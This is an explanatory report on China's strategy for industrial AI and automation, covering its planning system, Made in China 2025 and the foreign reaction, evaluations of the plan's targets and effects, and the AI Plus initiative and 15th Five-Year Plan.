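# China's strategy for industrial AI and automation, and international competition over advanced AI

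## How China plans industrial policy, and what industrial AI is

Industrial AI is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to design, make, inspect, move and maintain physical goods. It ranges from cameras that find faults in car parts to software that schedules factory production. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, with value added of nearly $5 trillion in 2025, or about a quarter of its economy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Inside China's Industrial Transformation* (2026). Since 2015 its government has published plans for bringing AI and robots into that sector, from Made in China 2025 to the "AI + Manufacturing" plan of January 2026. Other governments have responded with export controls, tariffs and industrial programmes. Analysts disagree about what this focus on manufacturing means for China's place in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models)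 and for the prospects of international agreement on governing such models.

Chinese policy documents are hard to understand in isolation. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, describe the system's design as "byzantine", with national schemes that often extend or refer to one another and are grouped under slogans such as "bridging short boards" (a short board is a weak link, after the shortest stave in a barrel).

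### The official motives

Three motives recur in the official case for automation: an ageing workforce, slow productivity growth and dependence on foreign technology. The current five-year plan, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, mentions demographic change as a new challenge for growth. Its table shows that in 2025 the economy grew by 5% and output per worker by 6.1%, which implies that roughly 1% fewer people were at work. Employers felt the pressure earlier. ChinaFile's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China’s Push for Automation* (2020) reports that factory wages averaged $3.60 an hour in 2016, 64% more than in 2011. In it, the owner of a 250-worker plant in Zhejiang dates the end of cheap, plentiful labour to that year.

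Even a 6.1% rise in output per worker can come partly from firms buying more machines, so the plan separately aims for steady growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) argue that China's older model of absorbing foreign technology and exporting cheaply had begun to yield diminishing returns by the early 2010s. They doubt that industrial policy alone will solve the productivity problem.

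Technological self-reliance means being able to make key technologies at home. It became urgent after the United States barred sales of components to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and then restricted Huawei's access to semiconductors. China's research spending has reached 2.8% of GDP, and the plan calls for it to grow by more than 7% a year. DiPippo and colleagues counted official phrases for 13 goals in Chinese academic journals between 2015 and 2025. Mentions of self-reliance grew most, followed by technology leadership. Productivity ranked ninth, and employment and wages came last. The method favours phrases that were rare in 2015, and it doesn't measure spending on each goal. Still, the results give some reason to think that the labour-shortage argument is the older and now lesser part of the case.

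AI first appeared in a national policy document in 2015, in the "Internet+" action plan, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Two years later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan discussed building a "first-mover advantage" but gave much less detail on how particular industries should use AI. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* dates AI's status as a strategic technology, and Beijing's active promotion of the industry, to 2017. The plan now matters mainly because it led to later documents with narrower subjects and nearer deadlines.

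### From the five-year plan to the city plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee began the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 by drawing up recommendations in late 2025. The State Council turned them into a draft and gathered comments, and China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the outline in March 2026, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Five-Year Plan Focuses on Industrial System and Opening Up* recounts. The plan covers many areas of national life, from computing power to nursing beds.

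State Council documents on single subjects rank below it, including the "opinions" that set national policy for ministries and provinces to carry out. The AI Plus initiative of August 2025, on applying AI across the economy and government, is one of these. Ministries then write implementation opinions for their own fields. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which leads policy on manufacturing, published the "AI + Manufacturing" plan with seven other bodies in January 2026. Provinces write their own versions, and cities write theirs under the provinces. The State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016) illustrates this delegation. It opens with an address to the provincial governments and ends with an appendix naming the ministries responsible for each technology.

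In practice the order is looser. *The Chinese Science and Technology Planning Sub-System* (Xiao, Xu and Naughton, 2022) reconstructs the complete family of science and technology plans for 2016–2020. It consisted of a 78,000-character State Council document at the top and, below it, 39 ministerial plans, 31 provincial plans and several hundred city plans, well over 400 in all. Yet five provinces finished their plans before the national plan appeared, Fujian by three months. Local plans had different priorities from the national one, and localities frequently missed their own targets. The plans still resembled one another because drafters at every level worked from the same higher Party and government documents, top leaders intervened in person, and provinces and ministries consulted while they wrote. Xiao and colleagues conclude that local plans do more than carry out central orders.

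### What binds whom

Since 12 March 2026, China's planning system has rested on a statute, the National Development Planning Law. The law formalises long-standing practice, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) includes a chart comparing the final text with its three drafts. Ministries and local governments must draw up specific arrangements for carrying out the national plan, and their own policies must fit its industrial directions. Central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks. A clause added in the final version requires provinces to send their draft five-year plans to the State Council's planning department for alignment before the provincial congress votes. Cities and counties must align with the level above them while keeping to local conditions.

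It is uncertain how much the law will constrain officials. Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature's law committee, expects it to curb arbitrary local deviations, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions*. But the accountability clause makes results only an "important reference" in judging whether officials have done their duty, and that wording did not change from the first draft to the last. The head of the planning commission has called for tying plan results to officials' appraisals, a call made many times before, according to China Policy's *5 year planning less mechanism more*.

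The plan binds companies less directly. The law describes it as guiding and regulating the conduct of "social actors", but the law's penalties apply to state personnel who abuse or neglect their duties, not to firms that ignore an AI target.

The current plan sets targets for 20 headline indicators. Eight are binding and cover schooling, carbon, air, water, forests, grain and energy. The other 12, including all six for the economy and innovation, are "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects the result and tries to create the conditions for it. The plan requires responsibility for binding indicators to be divided among particular bodies, but for industrial development it calls only for a favourable policy and legal environment.

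The numbers in China's industrial plans therefore work mostly as signals. American Affairs describes the figures in the "AI + Manufacturing" plan, such as 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027, as "directional indicators", with the details left to local officials. The World Economic Forum calls China's more specific industrial policies guideposts rather than mandatory directives. Officials learn from the numbers what will earn them credit and central money, and companies learn what to put in funding applications. DiPippo and colleagues point out that firms gain by showing that they belong to a favoured sector, which can reward political positioning over commercial performance. When Beijing reports that it has met such a target, some of the change may be relabelling.

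### The usual instruments

DiPippo and colleagues sort Chinese techno-industrial policy into 18 instruments. A smaller set recurs in the plans for industrial AI:

- State investment funds buy stakes in companies in favoured sectors. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and requires provinces to put in matching money.
- Subsidies give firms cash, or land and other inputs below the market price.
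- Vouchers pay part of a specific bill, usually for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. They typically cover 30% to 60% of the rental cost.
- Procurement rules steer public buyers towards chosen products, which gives new suppliers their first customers.
- Pilot zones let one district or industrial park try a technology or a rule before others adopt it.
- Orders to state-owned firms use the government's position as owner to decide what those companies build, buy or test. Beijing relies on them most in heavy, upstream and security-sensitive industries.
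- Standards fix common technical requirements, so that equipment from different makers works together. In March 2026 MIIT set up a committee to write them for humanoid robots.

China's mix of industrial support has changed since about 2022. Local budgets tightened, and direct subsidies, tax breaks and procurement levelled off or fell. DiPippo and colleagues find that the state relies instead on investment funds, targeted bank credit and mandates, which move part of the cost onto banks and companies, where it is harder to measure. Estimates that count only subsidies will therefore miss more of the total than they once did.

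Different policy tools also seem to have different effects. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, by Fang, Li and Lu, used language models to classify about three million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and matched the results to company records. *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that cash and land subsidies were associated with more new firms and more investment, while research support, industrial clusters and equity stakes correlated more strongly with productivity.

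### Central direction and local duplication

Local governments write most industrial policy. In the same data, provinces, cities and counties account for roughly 80% of policies and the central government for about 13%. The centre sets priorities, seeds national funds, writes standards and plans infrastructure. Localities offer compute vouchers, subsidies for models and schemes to attract skilled people, which FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes as bottom-up incentives. According to Fang and colleagues, policymaking turned back towards the centre in 2013, and local governments then complied more closely with central policy.

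Local governments duplicate each other's industrial projects because of how officials are promoted. American Affairs explains that provincial and city leaders advance by showing visible results in designated sectors within their terms of office. When the central government names a sector, each leader has a reason to build something in it, and copying a neighbour's scheme is quicker than designing one. Compute vouchers spread this way. The national planning commission encouraged them in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu and others now issue them. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Local investment funds add to the duplication because many are restricted in where they can invest.

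Industrial policies appear to work less well when cities copy them. Cities that borrowed policies without adapting them saw smaller gains in company sales, profits and productivity than cities that wrote their own. Differences between the cities may explain part of the gap. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* notes that the cities that copied were also less likely to use advanced tools such as research support. ChinaTalk sees the disappearance of some 80,000 Chinese AI companies in two years as a sign of the same policy, with state money arriving faster than the industry can use it.

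Beijing's remedy is tighter central control. The current plan calls for fewer and better plans, a crackdown on "vicious competition" and a unified national market with the same rules in every province. In computing, the central government already assigns roles through a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which sends work from coastal cities to eight planned hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap power. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this approach will suit factories. It finds that industrial policies imposed from above tend to fit local conditions poorly and do less for industrial growth. Rivalry among local officials also distorts how policies spread, but Luo, Wang and Yang estimate that the economic costs of centralising have clearly exceeded the benefits.

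### What counts as industrial AI

Saying that a factory "uses AI" can mean very different things. The simplest machine on the shop floor, a fixed-program robot, needs no AI because it repeats a path that an engineer has taught it. A welding arm on a car-body line moves through the same points for every car, so if a body sits two centimetres out of place, the weld is misplaced by the same distance. Most installed industrial robots work like this, with little AI or none. The World Economic Forum's figure of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China therefore measures automation and is weak evidence of AI use.

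Machine vision is software that interprets images, usually after training on many examples of sound and faulty parts. CITIC Dicastal, a maker of car parts in Hebei province, uses an AI system to check X-rays of its products for defects. The system now does 90% of the inspection work that people used to do by eye. This example and those that follow come from a paper the World Economic Forum wrote with a research institute of the state-owned utility China Southern Power Grid, and are best read as company or official claims.

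Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings to estimate when a machine is likely to fail, so that staff can repair it before it stops. Xinjiang Kunlun Zinc, a lead and zinc smelter, built models of its equipment for this purpose. It also uses process optimisation, in which software searches for better settings or schedules, to decide how to blend the raw material and control the smelting. The smelter reports 15–20% less downtime and 10–15% lower energy use, but does not say how much each technique contributed. At a tyre plant in Gui'an, in the south-west, a system that forecasts demand and coordinates production with sales cut the time needed to draw up the weekly schedule from 24 hours to one.

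All of these can run on small models built for one task. An industry model is a large model trained or adapted for a whole sector. CITIC Dicastal has one for manufacturing that answers employees' questions and retrieves production data. The company also links large and small models to tune processes, quality and energy use.

An industrial agent plans and carries out a series of steps with some autonomy. If a delivery of rubber to a tyre plant is late, a scheduling program produces a new timetable when someone asks for it. An agent would detect the delay, check the stock, order from a second supplier and change the timetable, perhaps stopping for a manager's approval. With an agent, the difficulty is whether the company can trust a chain of actions in its live systems, rather than whether one prediction is accurate.

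Embodied AI perceives and acts through a physical machine. A robot with embodied AI could pick an unfamiliar part out of a mixed bin and carry it to the line, adjusting its grip along the way, whereas a conventional welding arm can only repeat its path. In its current five-year plan, China promises shared training environments for such machines and faster commercialisation of humanoid robots. The plan lists embodied AI among the "industries of the future", which the World Economic Forum defines as industries still in incubation or early industrialisation.

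## Made in China 2025 and the foreign reaction to it

In May 2015 China's State Council published *Made in China 2025*, a ten-year programme for manufacturing. *Made in China 2025* called Chinese industry "large but not strong", meaning that it was the biggest in the world but relied on foreign companies for core technology and high-end equipment. It also described a "two-way squeeze" from rich countries, which were rebuilding their industries after the financial crisis, and from developing countries, which were taking over factory work. The plan aimed for China to join the world's strong manufacturing countries by 2025, reach the middle of that group by 2035, and be among its leaders by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

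### The ten sectors and smart manufacturing

The plan selects ten sectors: information technology; machine tools and robots; aircraft and spacecraft; offshore equipment and advanced ships; rail equipment; electric and fuel-saving vehicles; electrical equipment; farm machinery; new materials; and biotech drugs and medical devices. It lists technologies to develop in each. For robots, these include speed reducers, servo motors, controllers and sensors, which the plan treats as bottlenecks.

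Smart manufacturing applies to all ten priority sectors, and the plan makes it the "main line of attack" for integrating information technology with industry. In 2015 the term covered sensors, networked equipment, industrial software and robots in "key positions" on the production line, and had little to do with AI in its present sense. The plan mentions neural networks in passing, alongside quantum computing.

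In pilot projects, companies were to cut operating costs, production time and defect rates by 30% by 2020 and by 50% by 2025. These targets applied to demonstration sites at already strong companies, so meeting them would be weak evidence about the average factory. Other indicators covered industry more widely. The share of key processes under computer numerical control, in which a program guides the machine tool, was to rise from 33% in 2015 to 64% in 2025. Manufacturers' research spending was to grow from 0.95% of revenue to 1.68%, and output per worker was to grow by about 7.5% a year until 2020 and 6.5% after that.

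### Where the market-share targets come from

Foreign critics objected most to the targets for replacing foreign suppliers. The State Council's text sets only one such target in numbers, which was for China to secure its own supply of 40% of core components and key basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. It also calls for a larger market share for Chinese high-end equipment, without a figure. Elsewhere it gives the market the leading role and invites foreign companies to invest in several of the same industries.

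The targets for each sector come from a second document, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), by the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower. By 2025, Chinese-made mobile devices were to take 80% of the home market and 45% of the world market. For servers and high-performance computers, the targets were 80% and 40%. Chinese chip output was to equal 49% of domestic demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030.

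The roadmap has more than 250 targets, according to *Made in China 2025* (2025), a review by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress. Beijing calls the targets non-binding, but the commission considers them semi-official because they are so specific and a vice-premier, Ma Kai, publicly endorsed them. The committee that wrote the targets worded many of them as forecasts of what China was "expected" to reach, and some of the forecasts were poor. Two semiconductor analysts quoted by the commission found "highly questionable assumptions" behind the chip targets.

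Foreign accounts tend to treat the plan and the roadmap as one document. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026) lists 80% shares for mobile devices and high-performance computers as targets of the plan, although both figures come from the roadmap. The State Council itself set domestic supply targets only for components and materials.

### Tariffs, complaints and a name withdrawn

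In March 2018 the Trump administration finished an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The administration concluded that a wide range of Chinese policies, including Made in China 2025, were "unreasonable and discriminatory" (Branstetter and Li, 2022, *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*). The finding became part of the justification for a trade war. Between July and September 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25% on about $50 billion of annual imports from China and 10% on a further $200 billion. The Biden administration largely kept these tariffs.

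European companies had already complained in 2017, when their chamber of commerce in China published a broad critique of Chinese industrial policy. The EU and China spent seven years negotiating an investment agreement, but the European side froze it before it took effect, amid disputes that included industrial policy.

Beijing never announced that it was dropping the plan, so the evidence for a retreat is indirect. Branstetter and Li noticed that the government's web page on Made in China 2025 had not been updated since the trade war began. MIIT put the plan's name in the title of its 2017 guidelines for an industrial upgrading fund but omitted it from the following year's guidelines for the same fund. Listed companies also mentioned the plan much less in their annual reports after 2018.

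The policies continued. MIIT's *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025) includes a pledge to "resolutely promote the use of domestic products", as quoted in the South China Morning Post, which is close to what foreign governments had objected to in 2018.

### How far China met the targets

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission checked three kinds of roadmap targets: Chinese companies' position in world markets, the share of products and parts that China makes for itself, and specific technologies it was meant to master. The commission concluded that China had broadly succeeded in about half the sectors. The table gives examples from its scorecard.

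| Sector | Example of a target | Result | Most targets met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology (chips) | 50% of the home market by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 | No |
| Machine tools and robots | 80% of the home market for high-end machine tools and 70% for robots by 2025 | About 33% and 52% | No |
| Aircraft and space | 10% of the home market for large airliners by 2025; lunar samples by 2020 | 7%; collected in 2020 | Aircraft no, space yes |
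| Ships | 50% of the world market for high-tech vessels by 2025 | 48% of new orders for petroleum-gas carriers, 38% for natural-gas carriers | Yes |
| Rail equipment | 40% of sales abroad by 2025 | 16% | No |
| Electric and fuel-saving vehicles | 80% of the home market | About 91% in 2024 | Yes |
| Electrical equipment | Over 80% of the home market for new-energy generation by 2025 | Met | Yes |
| Farm machinery | 95% of the home market by 2025 | 90% in 2023 | No |
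| New materials | 85–90% of the home market | Category too broad to measure | Unclear |
| Drugs and medical devices | 5–10 new drugs approved abroad by 2025; hospitals buy 70% of high-value devices at home | 7 approved in the United States; 26–52%, depending on the device | Yes |

A single verdict for a sector can mislead. Medical devices and drugs share a passing grade, even though hospitals missed their purchasing target by a wide margin. Chips count as a failure, but China's share of world capacity for older types of logic chip rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Some figures also date from two or three years before the deadline they are used to assess.

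Judging how much credit the plan deserves is harder still. Chinese shipyards' share of world output by tonnage had already risen from 5% in 1999 to 36% in 2015, and it reached 53% in 2024. Chinese companies held more than 95% of the home market for wind turbines before the plan had begun to have an effect. The plan has a stronger claim to credit in solar equipment, where China's share of manufacturing rose from 47% to at least 80% over the decade.

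The commission attributes much of the pattern to access to foreign technology. Foreign train makers had to form joint ventures and hand over their designs to take part in China's high-speed rail network. Chip companies faced no such requirement, because China's exporters needed imported chips and Beijing could not risk shutting out the suppliers. Aircraft makers did form joint ventures, but a few foreign companies kept the most valuable knowledge to themselves.

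Other assessments differ mainly in what they compare. CKGSB's *Made in China 2025* (2025), from a Chinese business school, measures China against the plan's own goals and concludes that it has met most of them. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025), from an American research firm, compares Chinese companies with their foreign rivals and finds that in most of the sectors the Chinese companies still trail in global revenue, market share and the most advanced technology, although the technology gap is closing. China's share of world patents rose by more than four percentage points in electric vehicles, new materials, electronics and robotics.

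### What happened to the companies

Scorecards show what changed after 2015, but not whether the plan caused it. Branstetter and Li tried to isolate the plan's effect using company accounts. The government never published a list of beneficiaries, so they searched the annual reports of 3,486 listed companies for the plan's name and found it in those of 1,120. Their main sample covers 2011 to 2018 and includes 1,657 manufacturers, 718 of which named the plan.

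They used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much outcomes such as productivity changed after a company first named the plan, then subtracted the change at companies that never named it. They also controlled for company size, fixed differences between companies and shocks that hit all companies in the same year.

Branstetter and Li found that companies that mentioned Made in China 2025 received about 20% more in innovation subsidies, but no more in subsidies overall. These companies' research spending rose by 0.45 percentage points as a share of sales, against a sample average of 3.9%. The paper's abstract reports little evidence of a rise in research spending, but its tables and conclusion show this increase. The study found no statistically significant gain in Chinese or American patents, sales per worker, total factor productivity or profit margins.

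SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* summarises the journal version of the two economists' paper, published in 2024. In its reading, the plan redistributed subsidies without increasing the total. It also notes that the companies involved were already larger and more research-intensive before 2015, so simply comparing them with other companies would have made the plan look more effective than it was.

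The central estimate is a productivity gain of about 1%, with a margin of error from a loss of roughly 2% to a gain of nearly 5%. A modest benefit is possible and a large one unlikely, at least among listed companies in the first few years. Extending the data to 2021 gave a similar result. The evidence on patents is weaker, because officials considered patents when choosing companies, and those companies were already on a different trend. The extra innovation subsidies are also no longer statistically significant if every company in a targeted industry is counted as a beneficiary.

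Branstetter and Li also studied subsidies in general, with Ren, in *Picking Winners?* (2022). They sorted the direct subsidies that listed companies disclose by type and compared them with each company's productivity. These subsidies grew from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018, but the economists found little sign that the money made recipients more productive. This fits poorly with the link between research support and productivity that Fang and colleagues found in their much larger set of policies. Neither result is settled. Schindowski and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the systematic study of Chinese industrial policy was still at an early stage.

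### How market share can grow without productivity

If a subsidy lets a toolmaker double its workers, equipment and materials and make twice as many machines, it will probably take customers from its competitors. But its total factor productivity does not change, because each machine still takes the same amount of labor, equipment and materials to make. If the company then cuts its prices by more than the rest of the industry, its productivity may even appear to fall, because Branstetter and Li had to measure output by sales revenue instead of the number of machines.

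Chinese machine-tool makers gained ground in the low and middle parts of the market by charging less. In 2024 their revenue fell by 5.2% and their profits by 76.6%, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Chinese brands took 62% of the world electric vehicle market that year, but most Chinese makers of cars and batteries lost money or broke even. In past downturns, government support has kept struggling companies open and kept their workers and equipment in use. Fang and colleagues also list industry-wide overcapacity among the drawbacks of Chinese industrial policy.

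Subsidy rules can also shift market share. From 2015 to 2019 an electric car qualified for central government subsidies only if it had a Chinese-made battery, so a battery company could win orders without improving, because its foreign competitors were ineligible. Companies can also gain market share through acquisitions. When the Chinese conglomerate Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka in 2016, the deal put a Chinese-owned company among the world's five largest in robotics.

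The method may also miss some gains. The companies in the comparison group were also Chinese and received just as much state money in total. If better suppliers and engineers helped both groups equally, the difference between them would be zero however far Chinese industry had advanced. The study also leaves out new and unlisted companies. It is therefore stronger evidence against the value of being in this programme than against Chinese industrial policy as a whole.

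*The actual effect of China's "Made in China 2025" initiative*, by Branstetter and Li, argues that foreign policymakers may have overestimated the plan and risk an arms race in industrial policy by answering it with subsidies such as those in the American and European chips acts. Branstetter and Li add that the plan helped provoke retaliation against China, while they could find no benefits to offset it.

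### What later planners kept

Chinese planners still use much of the 2015 plan's language. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) retains the aim of making China a "manufacturing powerhouse" and the concern with "key and core technologies". It also brings back model factories and "little giants", the small specialised companies that the 2015 plan promised to cultivate.

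The published targets have changed more. The headline targets in the 2026 document are for AI models, software agents and datasets, while the 2025 electronics plan has targets for revenue, exports and the size of the server industry. These give foreign governments less to object to than the earlier target of an 80% share of the home market did. The EU Chamber of Commerce in China's *Made in China 2025*, a review of the plan after ten years, has a chapter on whether the more recent slogan "new productive forces" is the old plan repackaged.

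MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also sees a change in the plan's purpose. In its account, the plan began mainly as a way to escape the "middle-income trap", in which a country's wages rise too high for its low-cost industries to compete before it has developed more advanced ones. Self-sufficiency was then one of several aims. Technological self-reliance and the relocation of whole supply chains to China fully emerged as priorities only after 2015, and the strategy widened from upgrading particular industries to seeking leadership and control across all industries.

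## The AI Plus initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan

AI Plus, the policy for spreading AI through the economy and government, entered the government's annual work report in 2024 with little explanation, as Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* recounts. The explanation came on 26 August 2025, with the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a set of opinions addressed to every province and ministry. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, coordinates the work. It also wrote the text, according to Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*

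### What the State Council asked for

The opinions cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Industry includes farms and services as well as factories. The State Council wants companies to apply AI in "design, pilot testing, production, service, and operation", and promises to support industrial software and smart manufacturing equipment. It also encourages "AI-native enterprises", companies that build their structure and operations around AI from the start. The other five areas extend well beyond manufacturing, and include AI companions for the elderly and new research methods in philosophy.

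The second half of the opinions lists eight supporting capabilities: models, data, compute, application development, open source, talent, regulation and funding, and security. The State Council backs Chinese AI chips and very large computing clusters, and promises a supply of compute that is "accessible to all, easy to use, cost-effective, environmentally friendly, and secure". Publicly funded projects are to release their copyrighted content for lawful use, and officials are to explore ways of paying data owners according to the value their data adds. The State Council also wants "internationally influential open-source projects and development tools", and universities may count students' contributions to such projects towards their degrees.

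In one sentence on jobs, the State Council asks officials to assess the employment risks of AI and to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. This is in tension with the official argument that China needs automation because it is running short of workers. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had not seen a higher-level document deal directly with unemployment caused by AI. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had already protested against Baidu's driverless cars.

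The AI Plus initiative calls for use of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, China should have become a fully intelligent economy and society, though this goal has no numerical target.

### What the 70% target counts

English versions make the target look more precise than it is. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology refers to devices and agents, as does the official summary, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). The Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), refers to "applications such as" devices and agents, which leaves the list open. Elsewhere the text gives connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart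 home equipment and wearables as examples of devices, so a factory robot and a watch could both count.

The opinions don't specify whether the 70% is a share of people, companies or devices, or name a body to measure it. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the rate applied to the six areas or to the whole economy, and got conflicting answers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, a newsletter analysis, interprets the figure as 70% of people in China.

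China's official list of indicators for 5G mobile networks, *5G 应用发展主要指标* ("main indicators of 5G application development"), gives an exact formula for each one. Uptake among individuals is the number of 5G mobile users divided by the national population, with a target of 40%. Uptake among large industrial companies is the share that use 5G in production or other operations, with a target of 35%. The list calls the rate for people *pujilü* and the rate for companies *shentoulü*. The AI Plus opinions use *pujilü*, which is weak evidence that Geopolitechs is right.

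If the target does refer to people, China was well short of it when the State Council set it. In June 2025 the country had 515 million users of generative AI, about 37% of the population, according to official figures in the Taipei Times (2025), though the number had doubled in six months. But someone who only asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, and replacing old phones with AI phones would also raise the rate, so China could reach 70% with no change in its factories.

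A count of companies is just as open to interpretation. A hypothetical industrial park has 100 manufacturers in ten industries. Ten large companies employ 1,000 people each, and 90 small ones employ 50 each. All the large companies and 20 of the small ones use AI somewhere in the business, and these 30 companies belong to eight of the ten industries. One in five workers at these companies uses AI personally. Four of the companies let an AI agent run part of production.

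| What is counted | Out of what total | "Penetration" |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with an AI agent in production | All 100 companies | 4% |
| Workers who use AI themselves | All 14,500 workers | 15% |
| Companies that use any AI | All 100 companies | 30% |
| Workers at companies that use any AI | All 14,500 workers | 76% |
| Industries with at least one company that uses AI | The 10 industries | 80% |
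| Companies that use any AI | The 10 large companies | 100% |

Three of the six results pass the 2027 target, and one is close to zero. Counting agents instead of companies would produce another result. The telecoms firm ZTE has more than 80 agents at its factory in Nanjing, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026).

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for MERICS, Arcesati reads the percentages as aspirations rather than performance targets. The central government uses them to show Party officials and companies where it expects them to focus their effort, and the plans for individual sectors and provinces contain more detailed instructions. Sheehan agrees and describes the process as "call-and-response", in which Beijing names a priority and officials answer with projects of their own. After the 2017 AI plan, for example, a development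 zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI.

This reading fits how Beijing uses most numbers in its industrial plans. It also explains why a vague target can be useful, since a district that buys chatbots and a city that automates a steel mill can both report progress. But nobody will be able to tell in 2027 whether China met the target. Arcesati suggests output per worker in each industry as a better test than the number of robots installed.

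### What the 15th Five-Year Plan adds

The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The economist Martin Chorzempa counted the mentions for DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. The plan includes a box on AI Plus that covers the same six areas as the opinions.

The box has no percentages, however, and none of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures the use of AI. The closest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. That share grows when companies make and sell more chips and software, whether or not the buyers use them well. The box's only concrete examples for heavy industry are in energy: managing power grids, exploring for new resources and forecasting output from renewables. MIIT's "AI + Manufacturing"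 plan covers factories in more detail.

Part Three of the plan presents self-reliance in technology as the way to develop "new quality productive forces". In Marxist economics, the productive forces are the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to produce things. Xi Jinping uses the longer phrase to mean growth that comes from new technology rather than from more workers and investment. Trivium China treats it as a strategy for raising total factor productivity, and quotes Xi as saying in April 2025 that it should have "a more prominent strategic position" in the coming plan. The plan gives no figure for these forces. Regions are to develop them "in line with local conditions", so local officials can fit almost any advanced industry under the term.

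The plan lists robotics, new energy and aerospace among the "strategic emerging industries", which Beijing expects to grow large soon. It places embodied AI with fusion power and quantum technology among the longer-term bets. The plan promises work on core components for embodied AI and on models that combine a "large brain", which plans a task, with a "small brain", which controls the movements. It also proposes using embodied AI in dangerous jobs and in sectors short of workers.

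Some foreign coverage overstated the plan's language on AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and quantum technology. In EUCLERA's translation, the passage on "unconventional measures" covers chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next passage, on frontier science, which does not use that phrase. The measures therefore mainly target parts and tools that China still has to import, which AI also needs.

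The plan also gives the central government more say over where new data centres go. Local governments had built data centres to meet their own targets, often without checking demand or the power supply, according to Kendra Schaefer of Trivium in the DigiChina collection. The plan also encourages companies to rent computing power from large cloud providers. Schaefer cites an official think tank's estimate that about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing runs in the cloud, compared with 60% in the United States. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

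Government purchasing should help Chinese suppliers, because the plan calls for the state to buy more computing services and more domestically developed products. Charles Sun, another contributor to the collection, notes that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic goods when officials compare bids.

### What is new since 2015 and 2017

AI was only the 11th item in the 2015 Internet Plus plan, according to Geopolitechs. The 2017 plan was mainly about leading in AI technology, whereas AI Plus emphasizes using it. AI agents are the most obvious new element. They first appeared in the government work report in 2026, according to *China's digital push accelerates* (Li, 2026).

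Sheehan finds that the sections on compute, data and talent largely repeat existing policy, with a few additions such as the course credits. Judges have yet to settle whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work. In the opinions, the State Council calls for copyright rules "adapted to AI development", and Sheehan thinks courts could take this as a hint to side with the companies.

Sheehan doubts the old method will work as well this time, partly because the task is harder. Under Internet Plus, a restaurant could join a delivery platform and start taking orders. Fitting AI into a production line takes skilled engineers, and the state-owned companies that Beijing can most easily direct are often poorly prepared. In a 2022 survey cited by Trivium China, 60% of executives at such companies said their digital transformation was at an early stage, and only 4.5% said it was meeting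 expectations.

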